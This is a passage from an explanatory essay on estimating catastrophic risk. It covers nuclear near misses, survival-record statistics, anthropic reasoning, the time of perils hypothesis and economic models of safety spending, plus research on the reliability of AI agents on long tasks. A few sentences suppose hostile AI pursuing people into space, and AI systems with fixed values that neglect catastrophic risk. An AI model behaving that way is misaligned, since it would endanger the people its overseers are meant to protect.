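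Even the low figures are large by the standards of other dangers. In his lecture slides *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear policy specialist Bunn (2026) illustrates this with a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which adds up to 7.7% over 80 years, odds that few people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

### Near misses: luck or safeguards?

Because there are no nuclear wars to count, anyone estimating the risk has to rely on near misses. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss has come up tails, but a careful observer would note that the coin teetered on its edge in 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

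His engineering example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had never had a fatal crash before July 2000 and looked like the safest aircraft in the world. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. Then a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. An analyst could have seen the danger from the earlier tyre failures.

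The method works for Concorde because engineers can count burst tyres and agree on what counts as a punctured tank. Nuclear near misses are harder to grade. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through three of its four arming steps, and a single low-voltage switch prevented an explosion about 250 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said an explosion had been avoided by the slightest margin of chance, and a later official report concluded that the bomb was not safe enough to be carried on airborne alert. A defender of the design could reply that engineers install several barriers because some will fail, and that the last one held.

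Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on how often that switch would fail in a similar crash, and one crash is not enough evidence to tell. An explosion would have led to nuclear war only if someone had mistaken it for a Soviet attack, so even if detonation was likely, war was less likely.

The second case comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when American crews dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives two versions of what followed. In one, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but the submarine was never close to firing.

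If the first version is true, humanity was lucky to have the officer it did, but a safeguard also prevented one angry man from launching the weapon by himself. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25% that the crew would have fired, since one of the two officers wanted to. This is a guess based on two people, and he says no precise figure is possible. If the second version is true, the chance was far smaller.

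Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to estimate a probability from them because experts disagree about how close each one came to nuclear war. They contrast a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and others, who argued that many incidents came quite close, with a 2017 paper by Bruno Tertrais, who argued that none has since 1945. Counts also vary. A Lancet commission on global health threats, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, found 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The political scientist Andrew Bennett expects the real number of close calls to be higher than any public list shows, because governments keep some of them secret. Bennett argues that better case studies could raise the minimum but cannot give a precise estimate of the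 risk.

A long list of near misses can support either side. Suppose the 21 close calls were independent. The chance of escaping all of them was about 1 in 420 if each had a 25% chance of ending in war, and 81% if each had a 1% chance. Unless the world has been extraordinarily lucky, most of the incidents on such a list were not very close. (How far survivors can trust that reasoning is a separate problem.) Rethink Priorities noticed that many false alarms ended when officers checked for other signs of an attack and found none, which it treats as weak evidence that the checks work.

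The near misses refute the claim that deterrence reduces the risk to zero by making leaders too careful to fight. A bomber can crash or a radar can malfunction without any leader's decision. The near misses are much less useful for judging whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% a year.

### Is a number worth having?

Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, agrees with Hellman that the danger is unacceptable, and thinks any positive risk of a global nuclear war is too much. But he sees little use in quantifying the risk. He argues in their exchange that most people find stories easier to grasp than probabilities, and that anyone with an agenda can twist an estimate to fit it. An alarming figure also might not persuade doubters, because they would dispute it.

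Hellman replies that vague language lets people avoid the argument. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought the United States would need nuclear deterrence more or less forever, while McNamara thought that keeping the weapons indefinitely would destroy nations. Without even a rough figure, nobody can say which of them is right. Hellman also wants governments to state the highest risk they would accept. If they settled on one in a million a year, the exact value of his estimate would hardly matter, because any risk anywhere near it would be thousands of times above that limit.

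Cerf's standard is also hard to apply, because some measures lower one nuclear risk and raise another. Baum and colleagues give the example of keeping missiles ready to fire, which is supposed to deter an attack but makes an accidental launch more likely. Someone who rejects every positive risk still has to choose an alert level, and the better choice depends on which danger is larger.

The US Congress ordered a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on methods for assessing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The first report, published in 2023, reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods. James Scouras, who edited a Johns Hopkins volume on the same problem, compared historical case studies, expert judgement, engineering-style risk assessment and the theory of complex systems. In *Reflections*, he concludes that no single method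 is enough, so analysts have to combine them.

### Do crises change the odds of the next one?

The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye objected to the comparison with games of chance. He argued that political crises are more like throws of loaded dice than coin tosses, because the result of one can change the odds on the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. The near miss frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signing a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

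Nye is right about the history, but the Russian roulette argument does not require the years to be independent. His objection succeeds if leaders keep learning, so that each scare permanently lowers the risk, but not if they forget the lessons and the risk rises again.

Hellman considers this in his second step. The Cuban crisis might have taught both sides to avoid another, in which case one in three is too high. But two more events that could have started a similar crisis followed, which suggests that the two sides had not learned enough. He treats these considerations as cancelling out. He also concedes that the risk has varied enormously, and estimates that the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate only because nobody can tell when the next such month will come.

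Recent events offer little support for the idea that governments steadily learn from nuclear crises. Bunn reports that in 2022 US agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air battle between nuclear-armed states and also launched missile and drone strikes. Neither crisis led to nuclear use. On Nye's view, they might leave the governments involved more careful, as the Cuban crisis did in 1962. But the treaties that followed that crisis took deliberate work, and several later agreements that built on them have since collapsed.

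## What does having survived so far tell us about the hazard?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Hellman uses this record to argue against a hazard as high as 10% a year, but it is much weaker evidence against lower hazards. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been 44% at a hazard of 1% a year, and 92% at 0.1%.

Statisticians turn a record of 81 clean years into an upper bound by finding the annual hazard that would give such a record only a 5% chance. At a constant hazard h, that chance is about e^(−81h), which equals 0.05 when 81h is about 3. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3.7% a year. For any long clean record, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of years. It would take 300 clean years to lower the bound to 1% a year and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

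To get a probability for the hazard itself, you have to start with some belief about it and then update on the record. The bound alone does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the hazard is below 3.7%. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe the hazard is 5% a year could conclude that the world had been lucky, since there would still have been a 1 in 64 chance of 81 years without a catastrophe.

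The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, represents complete ignorance by initially treating every annual hazard h from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It then weights each value of h by the probability of the observed record if that value were correct. For n years without a catastrophe, that probability is (1 − h)^n, and the weighted average of h is 1/(n + 2). After 81 such years, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2% per year.

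Laplace's starting point is hard to defend here. It implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, which few people would have accepted in 1945. Someone who began by treating every annual risk between 0 and 2% as equally likely would now estimate the risk at 0.74% a year, down from 1%. With a record this short, the estimate still depends heavily on the starting belief.

Both calculations also assume that every year carried the same hazard. Until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only one country had the bomb, so a nuclear exchange was impossible. Counting from that test raises the bound to 3.9% and Laplace's estimate to 1.3%. The record limits only the cumulative hazard since 1945, which has probably been below 3, and not how that hazard was spread across the years. The average could therefore be low while the present hazard is high, and an observer who looked only at the average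 would miss the change, like the turkey before Thanksgiving.

A clean record also doesn't give a lower bound on the hazard, because a hazard of zero would produce the same record. The Russian roulette argument depends on the hazard staying high enough for the total to keep growing, and the evidence for that has to come from other sources, such as near misses.

### When nobody knows the hazard

Laplace's method gives a 51% chance of avoiding nuclear war over the next 80 years. Compounding his 1.2% over the same period gives only 38%, because it ignores that each further year without nuclear war would lower the estimate. His rule puts the hazard in year t, after t − 1 years without one, at 1/(t + 1). We used the same sequence earlier to show that a hazard can fall forever and still make catastrophe certain. In Laplace's case, the world stays the same and the estimate falls only because the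 observer is learning.

As a simpler case, suppose the yearly hazard is either 0% or 2%, with equal probability, and never changes. The chance of surviving the first century is 57%, calculated as in the earlier example of calm and troubled centuries. A constant hazard of 1%, the average of the two, would give 37%.

Suppose the century passes safely. The 2% hypothesis made this unlikely, so its probability falls from 50% to about 12%. The expected hazard is now 12% of 2%, or about 0.23% a year, and the chance of surviving a second century is 90%. The expected hazard is about a quarter of what it was before, even though the actual hazard has not changed.

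Suppose that half of 1,000 worlds are safe and the other half face an annual hazard of 2%. In the first year about ten are destroyed, or 1% of the total. After a century all 500 safe worlds remain but only about 66 of the others, so one or two of the 566 survivors are destroyed in the following year. The group's hazard falls because the most dangerous worlds drop out first, even though no single world becomes safer. The statistician Frank Proschan introduced this result in 1963, according to *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020).

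In such a mixture, the apparent hazard falls towards the lowest hazard in the mix. If that lowest hazard is zero, as here, the total risk can never exceed 50%. If it were 0.1% a year, catastrophe would still be certain eventually. A long clean record is a reason to expect catastrophe later than we otherwise would, but it refutes the Russian roulette argument only if a hazard of zero, or one that falls fast enough, was a real possibility from the start.

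### The half-life of an AI agent

The same problem has come up in research on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. Unlike with civilisations, researchers have thousands of failures to study. The research organisation METR times people on various tasks, mostly in software, and measures how often agents succeed at the same tasks. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the tasks agents could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time.

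Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. This fitted METR's results fairly well, although it implied that the tasks an agent completes 50% of the time should be only about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time.

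People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes. He also noted that the pattern could be an artefact of pooling people of different ability, and he warned in a footnote that pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the figures for AI.

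Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For every AI model k was below 1, typically about 0.6, and for people it was 0.37. If k is 0.6, an agent's hazard per minute is about 40% of what it was when the agent was a tenth as far into the task.

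The difference matters most where reliability must be high. If an agent succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks, it would succeed 99% of the time at tasks of about 52 seconds with a constant hazard, but only at tasks of about three seconds with a k of 0.6. Ord noted that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% task length 20 times greater, so nobody really knows how reliable the agents are on short tasks.

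In November, Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves alone could not support Ord's revised conclusion. A curve with a k below 1 could come from agents whose hazard falls as they work, but it could just as well come from tasks that each have a constant hazard and differ in difficulty, or even from tasks whose hazards rise. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than the value that had persuaded Ord.

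Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once, because both require two hours without a fatal error. The two-hour task is easier if the hazard falls during a task, because its second hour is safer than its first, and harder if the hazard rises.

Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, which together hold tens of thousands of runs. None of the formal analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results for all five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results for nine of the ten strongest models pointed the same way at first, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

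The test's weakness is that it treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task continued. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the hazard will seem to rise even if the agent doesn't become more error-prone as it works. To find out, researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run each version repeatedly. No one can do this with civilisations. We have only one history since 1945, and we cannot tell from it alone whether the hazard of nuclear war has fallen or was low all along.

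### Only survivors can look back

Observation selection is the bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Nobody can find human extinction in humanity's past, whether extinction is rare or common. If that makes a clean record worthless as evidence, we could learn nothing about the hazard even from millions of years of survival.

Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this is consistent even with a universe in which cosmic catastrophes sterilise a typical region every 10,000 years, since observers exist only in regions that have escaped by chance. They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival.

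Other planets provide evidence about most of the disasters considered. We know that none of Earth's neighbours has turned into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, because we would detect the black hole's gravity. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

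Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often vacuum decay could happen. If it often sterilised space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few later planets would survive long enough to host observers. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence, using a model of when habitable planets form, that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

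Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the calculation works only for a catastrophe that would have prevented the planet from forming had it happened earlier. If a hazard, such as asteroid impact, starts only when a planet forms and is constant from then on, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers. Earth's age then provides no information about the hazard. Kent is right about asteroids, supernovae and most of the other dangers on the list. His objection weakens the bound on vacuum decay much less, because vacuum decay at any time since the Big Bang would have destroyed Earth or prevented it from forming.

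### The anthropic shadow

Survivors can find evidence of past disasters that only sometimes kill everyone, but that evidence understates how likely the disasters are. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) imagined a giant volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in any million years and a 10% chance of leaving humanity alive. Over a million years, half of all possible histories contain no eruption, 5% contain one that humanity survives, and 45% end with nobody left. Only one in 11 of the histories with survivors includes an eruption, so an estimate based on the survivors' records would make an eruption look 5.5 times less likely than it is.

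Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. The deadlier the event, the more we underestimate its frequency, and they thought we should have no confidence in the historical record for an event that nobody could survive. They applied this to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, supernovae and extreme solar flares.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay, uses a version of Russian roulette to test the idea that survival provides no information. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives and must play again with either gun. If survival provided no information, the player would have no reason to prefer one gun to the other. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, whereas players who switch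 have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Survivors should therefore treat their survival as evidence that they hold the safer gun.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) finds two effects that cancel out in the volcano case. Humanity's survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that survival, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than usual, which is a reason to raise the estimated eruption rate. Ćirković and colleagues counted only the second effect.

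Suppose humanity has survived 11 million years with one eruption, and the chance of an eruption per million years is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Survival alone favours the lower figure by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption favours the higher figure by about 3.9 to 1. Together they favour the lower figure by 72 to 1, the same ratio that an ordinary count of eruptions gives with no correction for survival.

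Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth's volcanoes but is in no danger from them. She would exist whatever had happened on Earth, so she can use the record like any other data. Jack, on Earth, has the same record and geology. Each also knows which of the two they are, but that has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so Thomas concludes that they should reach the same estimate.

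Some of this is still disputed. A commenter on the 2022 essay argued that observers should take their own existence as given, but later withdrew the argument. According to the essay, the shadow does return if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, but that choice of comparison is arbitrary. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose conditioning on everything the observer knows, and find that the choice of comparison group makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, reach a mildly pessimistic conclusion from a different selection argument, which is that if long-lived civilisations were common, people would probably find themselves in one.

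The case against the anthropic shadow looks stronger, mainly because anyone who ignored their own survival would keep choosing the wrong gun. The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, which would very probably leave people alive to record it. If the chance of that is 99.9%, even the formula that Ćirković and colleagues use changes the estimate by no more than 0.1%. Survivors can therefore trust the earlier inference that most of the Cold War's recorded close calls were not very close.

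### Two million years without extinction

Humanity's survival is a much longer clean record than the nuclear one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same e^(−ht) formula to find the extinction rates that would give humanity at most a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long. For the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, those are rates above 1 in 87,000 a year. The roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* give the bound of 1 in 870,000 mentioned earlier. Even if we rule out only rates that give survival at most a one in a million chance, the 200,000-year record still gives a bound of 1 in 14,000.

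They also checked whether observation selection could have misled them. It could have if only a species that has already lasted a long time can develop science and date its own fossils. In their simplest model, science arises by chance at a constant rate, and correcting for selection changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is. The correction is small because, if extinction were common, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would have a short past. The bias becomes severe only if science almost never arises early, which they consider implausible. Thomas argues that they needed no correction, because a long wait for science is itself evidence that extinction is rare.

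Other evidence is consistent with the bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. These figures are less vulnerable to observation selection, since humans could have existed whether or not a particular extinct species lasted long.

The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over that whole period. Nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and AI systems did not exist for almost all of it, so surviving it is no evidence about them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war in 1962 was at least one in three. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on all natural causes combined.

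Modern conditions can also make an old danger worse, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have died out locally. The bound is still of some use here. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern life has made it at least 14, and perhaps 870, times more dangerous.

The survival record for an entirely new danger covers only the time since it appeared. If a technology has existed for ten years without causing a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on its yearly hazard is about 26%. The two million years before its invention do not lower that bound.

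## Can the hazard fall fast enough for survival to be possible?

The main reply to the Russian roulette argument is that the hazard need not stay constant. If it falls fast enough, the cumulative hazard stays finite and humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely. Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, today's high risk will drop to a lasting low level if humanity survives the current period.

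### A time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described such a period in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*. He imagined life on many planets discovering science, and with it the power to save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have stressed this idea's implications for anyone who cares about the distant future.

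In 2020, Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe this century, with AI accounting for more than half of the risk. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 83 million chance of lasting 10,000. So anyone who accepts Ord's figure and hopes for a long future must expect the risk to fall.

The hazard also has to fall soon. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving a dangerous period is 69% if it lasts two centuries, 40% if it lasts five, and under 3% if it lasts twenty.

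Holding the risk at a low level would only delay catastrophe, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Indefinite survival requires the risk to keep falling.

### Shulman's reasons for optimism

The researcher Carl Shulman makes this stronger prediction in a 2022 comment quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*. He thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and he gives seven reasons.

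Several of them concern protection and recovery. Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would have the technology to live through the nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Cheap local production would shorten supply chains, so an economy could regrow after a disruption. Colonies in space would survive a disaster on Earth.

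Shulman also expects that AI sharing human aims will block hostile AI and many other threats. Finally, he thinks advanced technology could keep policies stable, for example through an AI police force that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Most of these improvements could greatly lower the hazard but still leave some minimum risk that remains indefinitely. If better detectors stopped 99% of engineered pandemics, the risk from the remaining 1% would keep accumulating. Hellman made the same objection to halving the nuclear arsenals. Stable policy, by contrast, could end the exposure altogether. Shulman expects the world to shift from one situation to another until it settles into a stable one.

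Suppose each century brings a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance that the world becomes permanently and perfectly safe. If neither happens, the next century has the same odds. The chance that safety comes first is 1/10 divided by the sum of 1/10 and 1/6, or 37.5%. The risk stays at 1 in 6 per century as long as neither has happened, but catastrophe isn't inevitable because the world may become safe first.

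That example assumes an arrangement that never fails, which would be hard for any police force to achieve. The arrangement also has to be a good one, since a permanent tyranny could itself count as an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and economic growth, raises a related problem for a world run by AI systems. If their values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the danger, the systems may underestimate the risk and do nothing to reduce it.

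### Backup copies and shared threats

Space colonies could lower the hazard toward zero if humanity kept adding more of them and each faced separate dangers. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how many copies something needs to last forever.

Let μ be the chance that a copy fails in a given period. If N copies fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same period is μ^N. Survivors replace failed copies before the next period begins. With any fixed N the hazard is constant, so total loss is eventually certain. Adding one copy per period is enough to avoid that certainty, as *Survival Strategies* also found, but Sandberg and Armstrong proved that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time. This means adding one copy whenever the elapsed time has grown by some fixed factor.

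Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of failing per century, and humanity starts with one and adds another each time its age in centuries doubles. The hazard is 10% in the first century, 1% in each of the next two, 0.1% in each of the next four, and so on. Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before but has a tenth of the hazard per century, so its total risk is about a fifth as large. The chance of surviving forever is about 88%. After a million years, humanity would need only 14 settlements.

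The schedule needed, however, depends on how likely each settlement is to fail. If each had a 60% chance of failing per century, adding one at every doubling would be too slow, and extinction would be certain.

The plan can still work if some settlements share dangers. If half of them always survive or fail together, that half counts as a single settlement, and humanity needs about twice as many in total. The number required still grows logarithmically. But as with the archive of hard drives, the plan fails if the risk of one threat destroying every settlement never declines towards zero. Suppose the settlements in the example also face a shared threat with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying them all each century. After about 69,000 years, that threat alone will have halved humanity's chance of survival. By then the chance that all ten settlements will fail independently in the same century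 is 1 in 10 billion, so an eleventh would barely improve humanity's chances.

Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared threats to dominate in practice. The backup system itself could fail to notice a lost copy or to replace it with a working one. Several independent systems could check one another, but this would add complexity. There are also threats from outside the system. The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put new material for copies out of reach, and matter itself may not last forever. A large collection of backups could also become a tempting target for terrorists.

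Settling other planets would protect most against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are already unlikely to cause extinction soon. It would protect less against a hostile AI that could follow people into space. Thorstad adds that settlement would come too slowly to end the present danger, so humanity would first have to survive for a long time on one planet.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

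Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. People who can barely feed themselves won't give up much income to avoid a small chance of disaster. As they grow richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they buy more safety, which is a luxury in this sense.

In the 2024 version of the model, technology, A, grows at a steady rate and sets the maximum that society can consume. A planner chooses the share x of that maximum that people consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly hazard is a constant multiplied by A^α and x^β, where α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard and β measures how strongly consuming less reduces it. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while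 halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter.

The planner maximises total well-being over time, giving future well-being less weight than present well-being. Early on, the future is worth relatively little and people badly want more consumption, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later, giving up consumption for safety becomes worthwhile, so the share consumed falls and the hazard falls with it. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have applied the idea to pollution, which can worsen as a country industrialises and then improve once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

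Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, so every doubling adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit.

The planner spends more on safety until the well-being lost by giving up another 1% of consumption equals the benefit of the resulting drop in the hazard. That benefit is proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. When γ is 1.5, the value of the future levels off as consumption grows, but the well-being lost by giving up 1% of consumption halves each time consumption quadruples, so the hazard must halve too.

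If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually declines exponentially and indefinite survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is less than 1, the hazard levels off above zero. In the last two cases, catastrophe is certain even though the planner is acting optimally by its own standards. Caring more about the future lowers the hazard but doesn't change these results, as long as the planner discounts the future at all.

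The simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 2% a year, all typical values in economics. The hazard today is about 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure. It peaks at just under 0.2% roughly 25 years from now and then declines. The probability of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65%. The cumulative hazard over that endless future equals that of 430 years at today's rate.

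The 65% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and the scale of the hazard partly to match the Stern Review and partly to make the hazard's rise and fall easy to see. In the long run the hazard declines by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. To achieve this decline, people would have to limit their consumption to less than a third of what their technology allowed within a century of the turning point. They would still grow richer, because technology would grow faster than the share consumed fell.

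### What faster growth does to the risk

In the simulation, if technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the yearly hazard would immediately rise by about 22%. The probability of long-run survival would also rise, by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of danger on the way to a safer world. People who saw the hazard rise might still reasonably think the jump had been a mistake.

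Faster technological progress can lower risk by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. If the danger depends only on the level reached, moving through the levels twice as fast halves the risk along the way. A lasting acceleration can help more, because the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to protect it now. If catastrophe is certain anyway, a temporary acceleration does not change the long-run outcome.

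At the other extreme, stopping technology forever at a dangerous level would keep the hazard above zero and make catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard was probably lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repeats one would presumably end in disaster. Slowing growth can also make catastrophe certain. With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever.

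Permanent stagnation would make catastrophe certain in this model, but a ten-year pause at today's 0.1% hazard would lower the chance of long-run survival by only about 0.6 percentage points. The pause would be worthwhile if it gave people time to reduce the risk by more than that. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, therefore goes too far when it cites the research as a case against technological pauses and argues that waiting only compounds the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer.

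Their result applies when everything that affects the risk speeds up by the same amount. But vaccines and methods for engineering pathogens can advance at different speeds, and speeding up only the pathogen engineering could do harm. In their mathematical example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up. This makes the cumulative hazard infinite instead of finite, so the chance of surviving forever drops to zero.

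The effect of speed is also less clear when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, as in the economist Charles Jones's models. Doing experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged if each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, but can increase the total if running many at once makes each more dangerous. Acceleration is more likely to help if a planner responds well, particularly when one safety measure covers many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases can reduce the risk from several laboratories at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

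In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a new version that puts more weight on this trade-off. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage that 2PM quotes, transition risk can limit the safest growth rate, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

### Thorstad's objection

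Thorstad argues that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without strong reasons for it. He leaves open whether superintelligent AI could make the world permanently safe, but finds the arguments that don't rely on AI too weak. The hypothesis matters to his view of how much good it does to reduce existential risk, which depends heavily on how safe later centuries will be.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, according to *Summary*, Harris's digest of his paper. But Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of the danger, and Thorstad replied that the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. A society that consumed less could still invent something that destroyed it, so the model gave no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

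Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the hypothesis has had little defence, and offer their model as a defence. They reply that Thorstad's criticism applies to an earlier draft. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard, and the planner has to offset the increase.

That meets the objection as Thorstad stated it, but the planner still controls the hazard entirely by sacrificing consumption, and giving up all consumption would reduce the hazard to zero. This fits a danger such as a risky industrial process, which a government can ban at some cost to the economy, better than it fits dangerous knowledge. A government can't make Sotos's 3,000 biologists forget how to collapse civilisation, although it can spend money on detecting and containing whatever they release. Thorstad's doubt therefore becomes whether money can buy enough protection against every danger that technology creates.

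### Can people afford to stay safe?

The model assumes that it can, by requiring β to be greater than α. Suppose technology doubles and people put the entire gain into safety, keeping their consumption unchanged. With the simulation's values, the new technology doubles the hazard and the extra safety cuts it to a quarter, so the hazard halves. If β were 1 instead of 2, the two effects would cancel out. People could then lower the hazard only by becoming poorer, and could escape catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall to zero, which would also destroy civilisation.

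Trammell and Aschenbrenner have some evidence that safety is cheap at present. They draw on estimates by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, which imply that spending $400 billion over ten years, only about 0.06% of the world's consumption in that period, would cut the risk by more than 5%. That would put β above 86. But these estimates cover the first and easiest safety measures. The survival condition applies to a distant future in which people already give up most of their potential income, and nobody has data on what the next measure would cost them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the estimate only to show that safety spending has diminishing returns.

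The model also assumes a single planner who weighs all of society's interests. Real governments and companies would suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so they have less reason to prevent one. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one dollar in every 700,000 it consumed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and measures people take mainly for other reasons.

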